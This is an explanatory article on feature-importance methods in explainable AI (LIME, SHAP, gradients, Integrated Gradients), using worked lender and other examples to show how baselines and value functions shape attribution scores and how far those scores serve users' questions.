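# Feature importance as an explanation: what attribution scores can and cannot tell people

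## What does a feature importance score say?

A feature importance score, also called an attribution, is a number that represents how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output. These scores are used in explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make the output of complicated models understandable to people. The best-known methods for computing them are LIME and SHAP.

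A model here is a function that turns a list of inputs into an output. Developers run a training algorithm on past cases, such as old loans and how they ended, and the algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. Each input is called a feature, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a comment. The output for a single case is called the prediction, which may be a price, a probability or a credit score.

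When a model is short enough to read, the best explanation is the model itself, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out. A neural network with millions of internal numbers or a forest of a thousand decision trees is too large to read. For models like these, people compute an explanation separately, after training. This is called a post hoc explanation, and importance scores are its most common form.

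It helps to start with a model that needs no such help, because anyone can then check the scores by hand. Suppose a lender rates applicants with the formula

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt

in whatever units the lender likes. Across all applicants the average income is 5 and the average debt is 4, so the average score is 15 − 8 = 7. One applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 6, and gets 12 − 12 = 0. This applicant stands 7 points below the average. How much of that is due to income, and how much to debt?

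The question concerns one applicant, so its answer is a pair of local scores. A global score summarises many predictions, for instance by averaging the size of the income score over all applicants. The two can look different. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier to tell one species of iris from two others by measuring petals and sepals. Petal size mattered most throughout, but the classifier ruled out flowers of one of the other species because their petals were too small, and flowers of the second because theirs were too large. A global score would show only that petals matter, and averaging the signed local scores could cancel out the two effects.

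### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to a particular case. It is "model-agnostic" because it only requires sending inputs to the model and recording the outputs, without access to the model's internals. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME explains the prediction with a short list of weighted symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, while the absence of fatigue counts against it.

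The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* demonstrates the procedure on a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a model rates as spam with a probability of 0.99. LIME first makes many copies of the comment and deletes words from each at random. It then runs the model on every copy. In the chapter's sample, each copy that keeps "channel!" still gets 0.99, and each copy without it drops to 0.17. Next, LIME weights the copies by how close they are to the original. A copy that has lost one of its seven pieces gets a weight of 0.86, and one that has lost three gets 0.57. LIME then fits a small linear model to the weighted copies, using a 1 or a 0 for each word to mark whether the copy contains it. Finally, it reads off the linear model's coefficients, which are about 6.2 for "channel!" and zero for the other words shown.

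In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $x$ is the case to explain, $z$ runs over the perturbed copies, and $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros that describes a copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance between $z$ and $x$ grows. The user also sets a limit on the number of features with a coefficient other than zero, because a list of several hundred words would explain nothing to anybody. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues switch off patches of similar neighbouring pixels by painting them grey, since single pixels mean little to a viewer and change little in the output.

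For a table of incomes and debts, which has no words to delete, Molnar says the software invents new rows. It draws each feature from a bell curve with that feature's mean and spread in the training data, then weights the rows by their distance from the applicant. A setting controls how fast the weight falls with distance, and nobody knows how to choose it well. *LIME* includes a curve where one setting gives a positive coefficient and another gives a negative one.

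The lender's formula avoids this problem because its slopes are the same everywhere. If the fit keeps both features and adds no penalty for large coefficients, it recovers 3 for income and −2 for debt in any neighbourhood. Those coefficients are correct, but they are the same for every applicant. They are rates of change in the score per unit of income or debt, so they alone do not show how much each feature contributes to the 7-point difference between this applicant and the average.

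### The Shapley value: dividing a total among contributors

Economists had a method for dividing a total among contributors long before machine learning researchers needed one. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and it has become a central idea of cooperative game theory (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). It applies when a group of players produces something or incurs a cost together and must divide the result. Some players contribute more in a group than they produce alone, so their individual output is not a fair basis for dividing the total.

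To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as players and the prediction as the result. We also need a value function, $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are treated as known. For the lender, a simple rule is to give every unknown feature its average value. There are four possible sets, or coalitions.

| Features known | Income used | Debt used | Output |
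|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| income | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| debt | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| income and debt | 4 | 6 | 0 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. If income comes first, the output falls from 7 to 4, and debt then takes it from 4 to 0. If debt comes first, the output falls from 7 to 3, and income then takes it from 3 to 0. Income changes the output by −3 and debt by −4 in both orders, so those are their Shapley values for this applicant, and they add up to the gap of −7.

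The order makes no difference here because the two features act separately in the formula. In most models worth explaining, features interact, so the order can matter. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, both start at 0, and their values in the case being explained are 1 and 3. Revealing the first feature alone leaves the output at 0, the smaller of 1 and 0, so the second feature is credited with the whole rise to 1. In the reverse order, the first feature gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a score of one half.

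The general formula for $n$ features is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the step that feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With two features both fractions are one half, so income gets ½ × (4 − 7) + ½ × (0 − 3) = −3, as before.

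The case for averaging over orders rests on a theorem showing that it is the only rule to satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state them for models roughly as follows.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, where the baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that serves for comparison. In the example the baseline prediction is 7. Other names for this axiom are efficiency and local accuracy.
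- Dummy: a feature whose value never changes the output gets a score of zero. If the lender also stored each applicant's shoe size and the formula ignored it, shoe size would be a dummy feature.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable parts in the function, and have the same values in the case and in the baseline, get the same score.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so one can score each tree separately and average the scores.

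Each condition seems hard to reject, and together they allow only one set of scores for a given value function. However, the theorem does not determine which value function to use.

### SHAP: the Shapley value of a prediction

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. This is the average prediction when no feature is known and the prediction itself when all are known, and the SHAP scores add up to the difference between the two. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) recount in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that statisticians had earlier used the Shapley value globally, to divide the variation that a regression explains among its predictors.

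In a complicated model, the output at the average input can differ from the average output, so the usual method is to fill in unknown features with values from real cases instead of averages. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for a flat, against an average prediction of €310,000. The flat has 50 square metres, is on the second floor near a park, and does not allow cats. To estimate what the cat ban adds once the park and the area are known, one picks another flat at random and substitutes its floor. With the ban in place, the model predicts €310,000. One then substitutes the other flat's cat rule as well, which allows cats, and the prediction rises to €320,000. The difference, −€10,000, is a single noisy sample of the ban's contribution, so one repeats this with other flats and other combinations of known features and averages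 the results. A full set of scores might be +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, €0 for the floor and −€50,000 for the ban. These sum to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction for this flat and the average prediction.

The computation grows quickly with the number of features. Two features make 4 coalitions, ten make 1,024, and thirty make more than a billion, so in practice software samples coalitions or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to shorten the calculation.

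One of the sampling methods fits a linear model, as LIME does. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a known feature, and fits the linear model to the outputs. For the lender, 7 − 3 × (income known) − 4 × (debt known) reproduces all four outputs in the table exactly. With more features and a more complex model, the fit is only approximate, and the coefficients depend on how much weight each coalition gets. LIME sets these weights by a rule of thumb about closeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that a different set of weights, which favours coalitions that are almost empty or almost full, makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. They named this method Kernel SHAP. It estimates all the scores together in one regression and needs fewer queries to the model than the ordinary formula for similar accuracy.

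For linear models there is no need to sample anything. If the features are independent of one another, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

or, in words, the coefficient times the distance from the mean. For income that is 3 × (4 − 5) = −3, and for debt −2 × (6 − 4) = −4. The reason is the one already visible in the lender's table: revealing a feature moves the output by the same amount whatever else is known, so the average over orders has nothing to average. Independence matters because, if people with large debts tended to have low incomes, learning the debt would also change one's best guess about the income. SHAP comes in several versions, which treat that situation differently.

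### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a more direct approach because they are differentiable. The gradient of a model at a given input has one entry for each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone increases by a very small amount. Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient as an explanation for classifiers in general. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the prediction, and its size shows how strongly.

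Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the same idea to image recognition in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that the size of a pixel's coefficient measures its importance in a linear model, and that a network is approximately linear near any particular image, with the gradient acting as the coefficients. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest of the three colour channels' values for a colour picture, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients during training.

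For the lender's formula, the gradient is 3 for income and −2 for debt, the same as LIME's coefficients. Like those coefficients, these values are rates and need not add up to any particular total. The gradient can also miss a feature's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function of one feature that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no importance, although the feature alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

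Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to collect the slopes along the whole way from a baseline to the input instead of looking only at the end. One draws a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the slope of each feature along that line, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

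In the example with the flat stretch, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, although the earlier theorem singles out the Shapley value. The Shapley value changes one feature at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, while Integrated Gradients changes all the features together along a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. The two methods can give different scores for the same function. In the earlier example, where the function returns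 the smaller of two features with values 1 and 3, the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Integrated Gradients gives the first feature the entire 1 and the other 0, because the first is smaller all along the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

### What the number means

If the baseline is the lender's average applicant, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as SHAP, −3 and −4, because the slopes are constant. This applicant's numbers are shown below, next to the rates.

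| Method | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and LIME fitted to the raw values | 3 | −2 | no meaning |
| SHAP, and Integrated Gradients from the average applicant | −3 | −4 | −7, the gap to the average |

Income appears with opposite signs, and both are correct. It gets a 3 because a higher income raises the score in this formula, and a −3 because this applicant earns less than average.

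A SHAP or Integrated Gradients score is a feature's share of the gap between this prediction and a baseline, in the units of the prediction. This applicant is 7 points below the average, and the −4 for debt means that the method attributes 4 of those points to debt. The −4 is a different quantity from the coefficient of −2 and from the 12 points that the formula subtracts for a debt of 6.

A feature importance score is incomplete without its baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with people it has approved, whose average income is 7 and average debt 3. Their average score is 21 − 6 = 15, so the gap grows to −15, and the shares become −9 for income and −6 for debt. Income now outweighs debt, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. *Shapley Values* gives a real example. A model that predicts the sex of penguins gave one male bird a probability of 0.21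 of being female, against an average of 0.51. When the bird was compared with all the penguins in the data, its bill length counted most towards female, while most of its features pointed to male. When it was compared only with penguins of its own species, its body weight explained the low probability.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) find that every attribution score depends on choices about what an absent feature means, what to compare with, which path to follow, which neighbourhood counts as local, or how to pass credit back through the layers of a network. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and ask researchers to report these choices along with the scores. They also distinguish attribution, the narrow task of dividing one prediction among its features, from interpretability and explanation. They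 call a model interpretable if people can follow it from its structure, and treat explanation as a wider category that includes examples, rules and statements about what would have led to a different result.

People who see the scores rarely have that narrow task in mind. A loan officer who sees −3 for income and −4 for debt might ask whether the larger number means that debt causes borrowers to default. The officer might also ask whether the applicant's score would rise by four points if the applicant paid off two units of debt, and whether the same reasoning would hold for a more complex model. If the lender's data had a column for sex and its importance score were zero, the officer might ask whether the lender was treating men and women alike. The applicant, who wants the loan, might ask whether to take the −4 as advice to deal with the debt first.

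## What do people want from an explanation of a model?

The loan officer and the applicant are looking at the same two numbers, −3 for income and −4 for debt, but they have different questions. The model's developers want to know whether anything in it is broken, and an auditor wants to know whether it uses a feature that the law forbids, such as sex. An economist who studies the lender's records may care about the model only as a way to learn why borrowers default.

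| Person | Question | What the answer helps them decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What is broken? | Whether to repair the data or retrain the model |
| Auditor | Does the model use a forbidden feature? | Whether to approve the model or challenge it |
| Decision maker | Should I follow this output? | Whether to lend to this applicant |
| Affected person | Why me, and what can I do? | Whether to contest the decision, or what to change before applying again |
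| Scientist | What is true of the world? | Which hypothesis to test next |

Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that people ask for explanations in order to decide something, and formalizes this with the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose a woman suspects that a lender refused her a loan because of her sex. If she sues, she gains 10 if the lender is biased and loses 5 if it is not. She puts the chance of bias at 30%, so suing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 to her, and she does nothing. An explanation that raises her estimate to 50% makes suing worth 2.5, so she sues. One that raises it only to 32% leaves suing at −0.2, so it has no value for this decision, however accurate it is. Watson therefore argues that how good an explanation is depends on who asked for it, though he denies that all explanations are equally good.

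*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides the people who need explanations into four groups: developers, validators such as auditors, operators, and the subjects of decisions. It warns against relying on job titles, because a developer, a theorist and a data scientist may all want to understand the model better. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people who build a system typically ask whether it is working as intended, while a person subject to its decisions may ask "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" For generative AI, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) finds few systematic studies that compare the needs of developers, end users and policymakers.

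Some of what people want from an explanation is information that was never an input to the model, which an importance score cannot supply. One doctor who took part in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) wanted to see the cost of medications next to the system's output, to judge whether patients could afford the treatment. Another doctor wanted to know what other clinicians were doing, so that their treatments would not work against each other. A teacher in the same study wanted to be sure that counsellors had consulted teachers before placing a student.

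### Dignity, action and justification

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who study law and technology, distinguish three reasons people want explanations, and Kumar and colleagues use them to test SHAP. The first is dignity. Many people feel it is wrong to make an important decision about someone without telling them why, even if they can do nothing with the reason. The second is action, because people who know how a decision was made may be able to get a different one. The third is justification. Once people know the model's rules, they can argue about whether those rules are acceptable.

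The affected person in the table has a stake in all three. Auditors mostly want justification, as do developers and loan officers when they judge whether a model or a single output is sound. The scientist's question fits none of them well.

Dignity is the hardest motive to test because there is no task that a good explanation would help the person do better. Kumar and colleagues turn instead to research on what people accept as an explanation in everyday life.

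### "Why P rather than Q?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews much of that research, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its central finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, even if they do not mention the alternative. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well.

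The same holds for a classifier. Miller imagines one that sorts pictures of arthropods. In this example, beetles have six legs and two eyes, spiders have eight of each, and flies have six legs and five eyes. If the classifier labels a picture as a beetle and the user expected a spider, pointing to the six legs is enough. If the user expected a fly, the legs are irrelevant, and an explanation of the same label for the same picture has to mention the eyes.

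Some philosophers disagree that every such question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people often ask about a plain fact because they are curious how it fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. On this view, the scientist may want a fuller account, but a refused applicant who had hoped for approval is still likely to ask why they were refused rather than approved.

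Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead select one or two causes out of very many. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read a short story about a Mr Jones, who dies in a car crash. A diagram of the crash's causes contains more than 20 events and 30 causal links. When participants completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to change whatever was abnormal in the version they had read, either Mr Jones's unusual route home or his leaving work early. For the same reason, people explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both.

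These experiments were about crashes and everyday mishaps, so applying their findings to credit models is an inference. The inference is plausible, because anyone explaining a model with hundreds of features also has to choose what to mention.

Miller adds that people prefer causes to statistics, and that explaining is social, much like a conversation. In his imagined dialogue, the user asks why the system labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, then how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and then why it did not consider an octopus. A chart of importance scores does not answer the second or third question. Miller argues that listing the causes of an event is only one part of explaining it, and often the easiest.

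### The contrast built into SHAP

SHAP scores do involve a contrast, because they divide the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction among the features. Kumar and colleagues interpret them as explaining why the case got its prediction rather than the average one. The comparison is with the average even if the user had a different one in mind.

The average prediction may not correspond to any real case. Kumar and colleagues remark that it may be a value nobody expects, although statisticians call it the "expected value". Suppose a model outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and approves 60% of applicants. The average is 0.6, which no applicant can receive. A refused applicant's scores add up to −0.6 and explain why the output was 0 rather than 0.6, but the applicant wants to know why it was 0 rather than 1.

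The average is a sensible foil in one respect, because comparing a case with ordinary ones removes some of the background conditions that people leave out of their own explanations. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, so replacing its value with one from another launch changes nothing, and its score is zero. In the lender's formula, too, a feature at its average scores zero.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over orders gives a sensible summary. Each step, in which one more feature becomes known, is a small contrast. The Shapley value averages all these contrasts, but people treat some as more meaningful than others.

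Their example, which Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations, M₁ or M₂. The temperature is necessary for long wings. Either mutation is sufficient at the right temperature, so neither is necessary. Lipton holds that people comparing a long-winged beetle with an ordinary one prefer to cite the temperature, even if they know the long-winged beetle has M₁.

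Kumar and colleagues do not work out Shapley values for the beetle, but they are easy to calculate. The baseline can be a beetle with neither mutation, kept at the wrong temperature, and the output can be 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones. If the beetle being explained has only M₁, the output rises to 1 only when both M₁ and the temperature are known. Whichever becomes known second gets the credit, so each receives one half. If the beetle has both mutations, the temperature receives two thirds and each mutation one sixth. In Lipton's case, where only M₁ is at work, the mutation and the temperature therefore rank equally.

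The scores correctly divide the output between the features of one beetle. They leave out the fact that, in the whole group, every long-winged beetle grew up at the right temperature while only some have M₁. People who prefer to cite the temperature are using that fact.

### Choosing the baseline to fit the question

Part of this criticism is about the default baseline, which users can change. If the baseline is a beetle that also has M₁ but lived at the wrong temperature, the temperature gets the full score of 1 and the mutation gets 0. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) recommend that users always start with a contrastive question, then pick reference cases that fit it, and then compute scores. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, a user would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

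They tried this on loan data from Lending Club. Their model predicted a 0.28 probability of default for one applicant, who was refused the loan under a rule that accepted only 15% of applications. Positive scores here mean a higher risk of default.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
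| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| *Average prediction of the comparison group* | *0.14* | *0.05* |

The last three features seem to have played no part when the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, most of whom were also refused. But they account for about a third of the gap between this applicant and the people who got loans.

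Watson goes further and lets users fix some features as well as choose the foil. In one of his examples, a person wants to know why her credit score is average instead of better than average. With the lender's formula, an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 has the average credit score of 7, and under the default baseline both of her SHAP scores are zero, which doesn't answer the question. Compared with the approved applicants, whose average income is 7 and average debt 3, her credit score is 8 points lower, and her SHAP scores are −6 for income and −2 for debt. She could also ask to be compared only with people of similar age and income, which in effect sets the SHAP scores of those features to zero.

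Even when the reference group is well chosen, a feature's score can hide large effects, because it is the average of the scores against each member of the group. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained one prediction of 210. The hour of the day scored only 3, against 47 for the temperature, because its positive and negative scores had cancelled out. When they compared this case with other hours one at a time, the hour of the day had the largest score, positive or negative, in over 60% of the comparisons. The average was also unreliable in small samples. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average score ran from −36 to 15, and at the time the official Kernel SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 cases. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the scores as well as the mean, or grouping the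 reference cases into clusters that give similar scores.

Choosing a baseline therefore resolves the complaint that SHAP uses a foil nobody asked about, but not the complaint about averaging over feature orders, which every Shapley value involves. Someone also has to know the user's foil, and Miller points out that people often leave it unspoken. A lender that chooses the comparison for its applicants has some control over which features look important.

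### Scores as a guide to action and judgement

A better foil does not make the scores into advice. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$$

A person with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, the highest the function can give. The average output is 0, so the feature has a score of +2. Someone who sees a large positive score for an above-average value might try to raise the value further, but any change in $x$ lowers the output. Using a successful applicant as the baseline does not solve this problem when there are several features, because the effect of changing one input to that applicant's value is only one of the contrasts that the Shapley value averages.

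On justification, Kumar and colleagues list questions data scientists might have about a model. Did something go wrong in processing a feature's data? Does the model depend on accidental patterns in the training data? Is it biased in a way it should not be? Would adding or removing a certain feature make it more accurate? They accept that importance scores can help people start investigating any of these questions, but they see no direct answers in the scores.

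They also worry about what people do with a score when they have no clear idea of what it means. They cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, who observed a corporate data science team presenting a model to project managers. The managers judged the model useful because some of the highly ranked features in its feature importance list matched their business intuitions. When other rankings seemed odd, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not understand. This was only one meeting, but it shows how a list of scores can fail as a test. The managers counted the expected rankings in the model's favour and did not hold the odd ones against it, so no ranking would have led them to reject the model.

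### What practitioners report

A more recent survey gives some idea of how common these problems are. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Of the 43 who responded, 34 had used post hoc methods. The main results are about these 34, around 70% of whom worked at universities. Respondents could give several answers to most questions.

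Twenty-four respondents (70.6%) used feature attribution, more than any other kind of method, and they named 16 techniques. When asked why they had chosen their method, 52.9% of respondents said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said that it was popular, and 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

The intended audiences were machine-learning researchers and practitioners (61.8%), experts in other fields (50%) and non-experts (29.4%). The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). Only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. The goal of enhancing trust can conflict with helping a decision maker judge whether to follow an output, since sometimes they should not follow it. Miller notes that the person explaining may want to persuade a listener who wants to understand.

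Many respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of their explanations, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. To judge correctness, 44.1% compared the explanations with expert knowledge. This comparison can show that an explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, meaning agreement between the explanation and what the model actually does, because a model may work in a way no expert would expect. Another 23.5% had not checked correctness, and most of them assumed the explanations were correct because the explanations matched what they expected.

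Even so, 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and 32.4% said moderately. Only one person reported no help. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. With 34 respondents, each person accounts for about three percentage points. The survey gives better evidence that users like these methods and cannot check them than of how much the methods help.

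In the same paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% reported a study with human users and 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve.

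These figures are approximate. When the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, they disagreed with the language model on three, an agreement rate of 88%. An error rate of that size could noticeably shift a figure as small as 11%. The choice of conferences also matters, because the survey did not cover those in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

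## Is there one correct score for each feature?

People usually justify SHAP by citing the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. That theorem doesn't establish that the lender's applicant has one correct score for income and one for debt, or that any method giving different numbers is wrong.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the proof applies only after somebody has chosen a value function. A model needs complete inputs, so somebody has to decide what the lender's formula should output for an applicant whose debt is unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi list nine earlier approaches to this choice, seven of which explain single predictions, and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

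### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

In the formulas below, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case to explain, $S$ is the set of known features, and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown ones.

- Baseline Shapley takes the unknown features from a single reference input $x'$, so $v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$.
- The random-baseline version does the same with many reference inputs drawn from the data and averages the outputs, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$. Most researchers call this the interventional or marginal version.
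- The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known values, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$.

If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional versions agree. Suppose instead that low incomes and large debts go together in the lender's data. Applicants with an income of 4 have an average debt of 6, and applicants with a debt of 6 have an average income of 4.5. The overall averages are still 5 for income and 4 for debt, and the applicant still has an income of 4 and a debt of 6.

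| Features known | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 |
| income | 4 | 0 |
| debt | 3 | 1.5 |
| income and debt | 0 | 0 |

The interventional column repeats the lender's first table, with scores of −3 for income and −4 for debt. In the conditional column, the low income already implies a debt of about 6, so the output falls to 0 at once. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional scores of −4.25 for income and −2.75 for debt. Debt matters more in the interventional version and income matters more in the conditional one, although the applicant, the formula and the data are the same.

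Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. In practice, it therefore estimates the interventional version.

### A score for a feature the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other feature, $x$. Nearly all the data are split equally between two points, $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, so the average output is about 2.5. The case to explain is a very rare point, $(5, 5)$, where the output is 25.

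Under the conditional version, learning that $y$ is 5 raises the expected output to 25, and so does learning that $x$ is 5, because the only point in the data with $x = 5$ is (5, 5). Whichever feature comes first gets the whole rise of 22.5, so each feature scores 11.25. The interventional version gives 22.5 to $y$ and nothing to $x$.

The dummy axiom allows a score of 11.25 for $x$, which the model doesn't use, because the axiom applies to the value function. Learning $x$ changes the expected output, so $x$ is not a dummy there. People who read the scores usually care whether the model itself uses a feature. An auditor checking that a lender ignores sex could see a large score for sex and wrongly conclude that the lender's formula uses it.

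Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicted how far diabetes would progress in a year, based on ten features of 442 patients. They fitted the model with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement had nonzero coefficients, so the other seven features were dummies. Baseline Shapley gave the dummies scores of zero, but the conditional version did not.

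The conditional scores were also fragile. If a patient's value on every feature is unique in the data, any single feature is enough to identify the patient. The first feature revealed is then credited with the whole gap, and all ten end up with equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data produces this result for every patient. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on the cutoff for a near match. Newer software avoids exact matching by modelling how the features depend on one another, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables to do this. Better estimates reduce the fragility, but features the model doesn't use still receive credit because of how the scores are defined.

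Conditional scores are linear when every model is scored on the same list of features, although they have also been criticized for breaking linearity. Take one model that outputs $y^2$ and another that outputs $x$. If both features are scored each time, $y$ gets 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which add up to its score of 13.25 in the sum of the two models. The criticism relies on scoring each model only on the feature it uses. In that case, $y$ gets 22.5 in the first model and 0 in the second, which do not add up to 13.25. For the same reason, scoring each tree in a random forest only on the features it uses, and then averaging, can give the wrong conditional scores for the forest.

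### One baseline, two unique answers

A fixed baseline solves the dummy problem. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, given some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further requirements. Their theorem covers the choice of value function too. The first further requirement is that units do not matter, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second, demand monotonicity, is that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower the feature's score.

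However, Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which replaces demand monotonicity with proportionality. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give different scores for $(x_1+x_2)^3$, which is 216 at the input (5, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients divides the 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, into 180 and 36. Baseline Shapley averages what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The first feature adds 125 or 216 − 1 = 215, so it gets 170. The second adds 1 or 216 − 125 = 91, so it gets 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients result "a bit more principled" here. They also note that Baseline Shapley tests stranger inputs. With a black picture as the baseline, it produces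 patchworks of black and real pixels, while Integrated Gradients only makes the picture darker or lighter.

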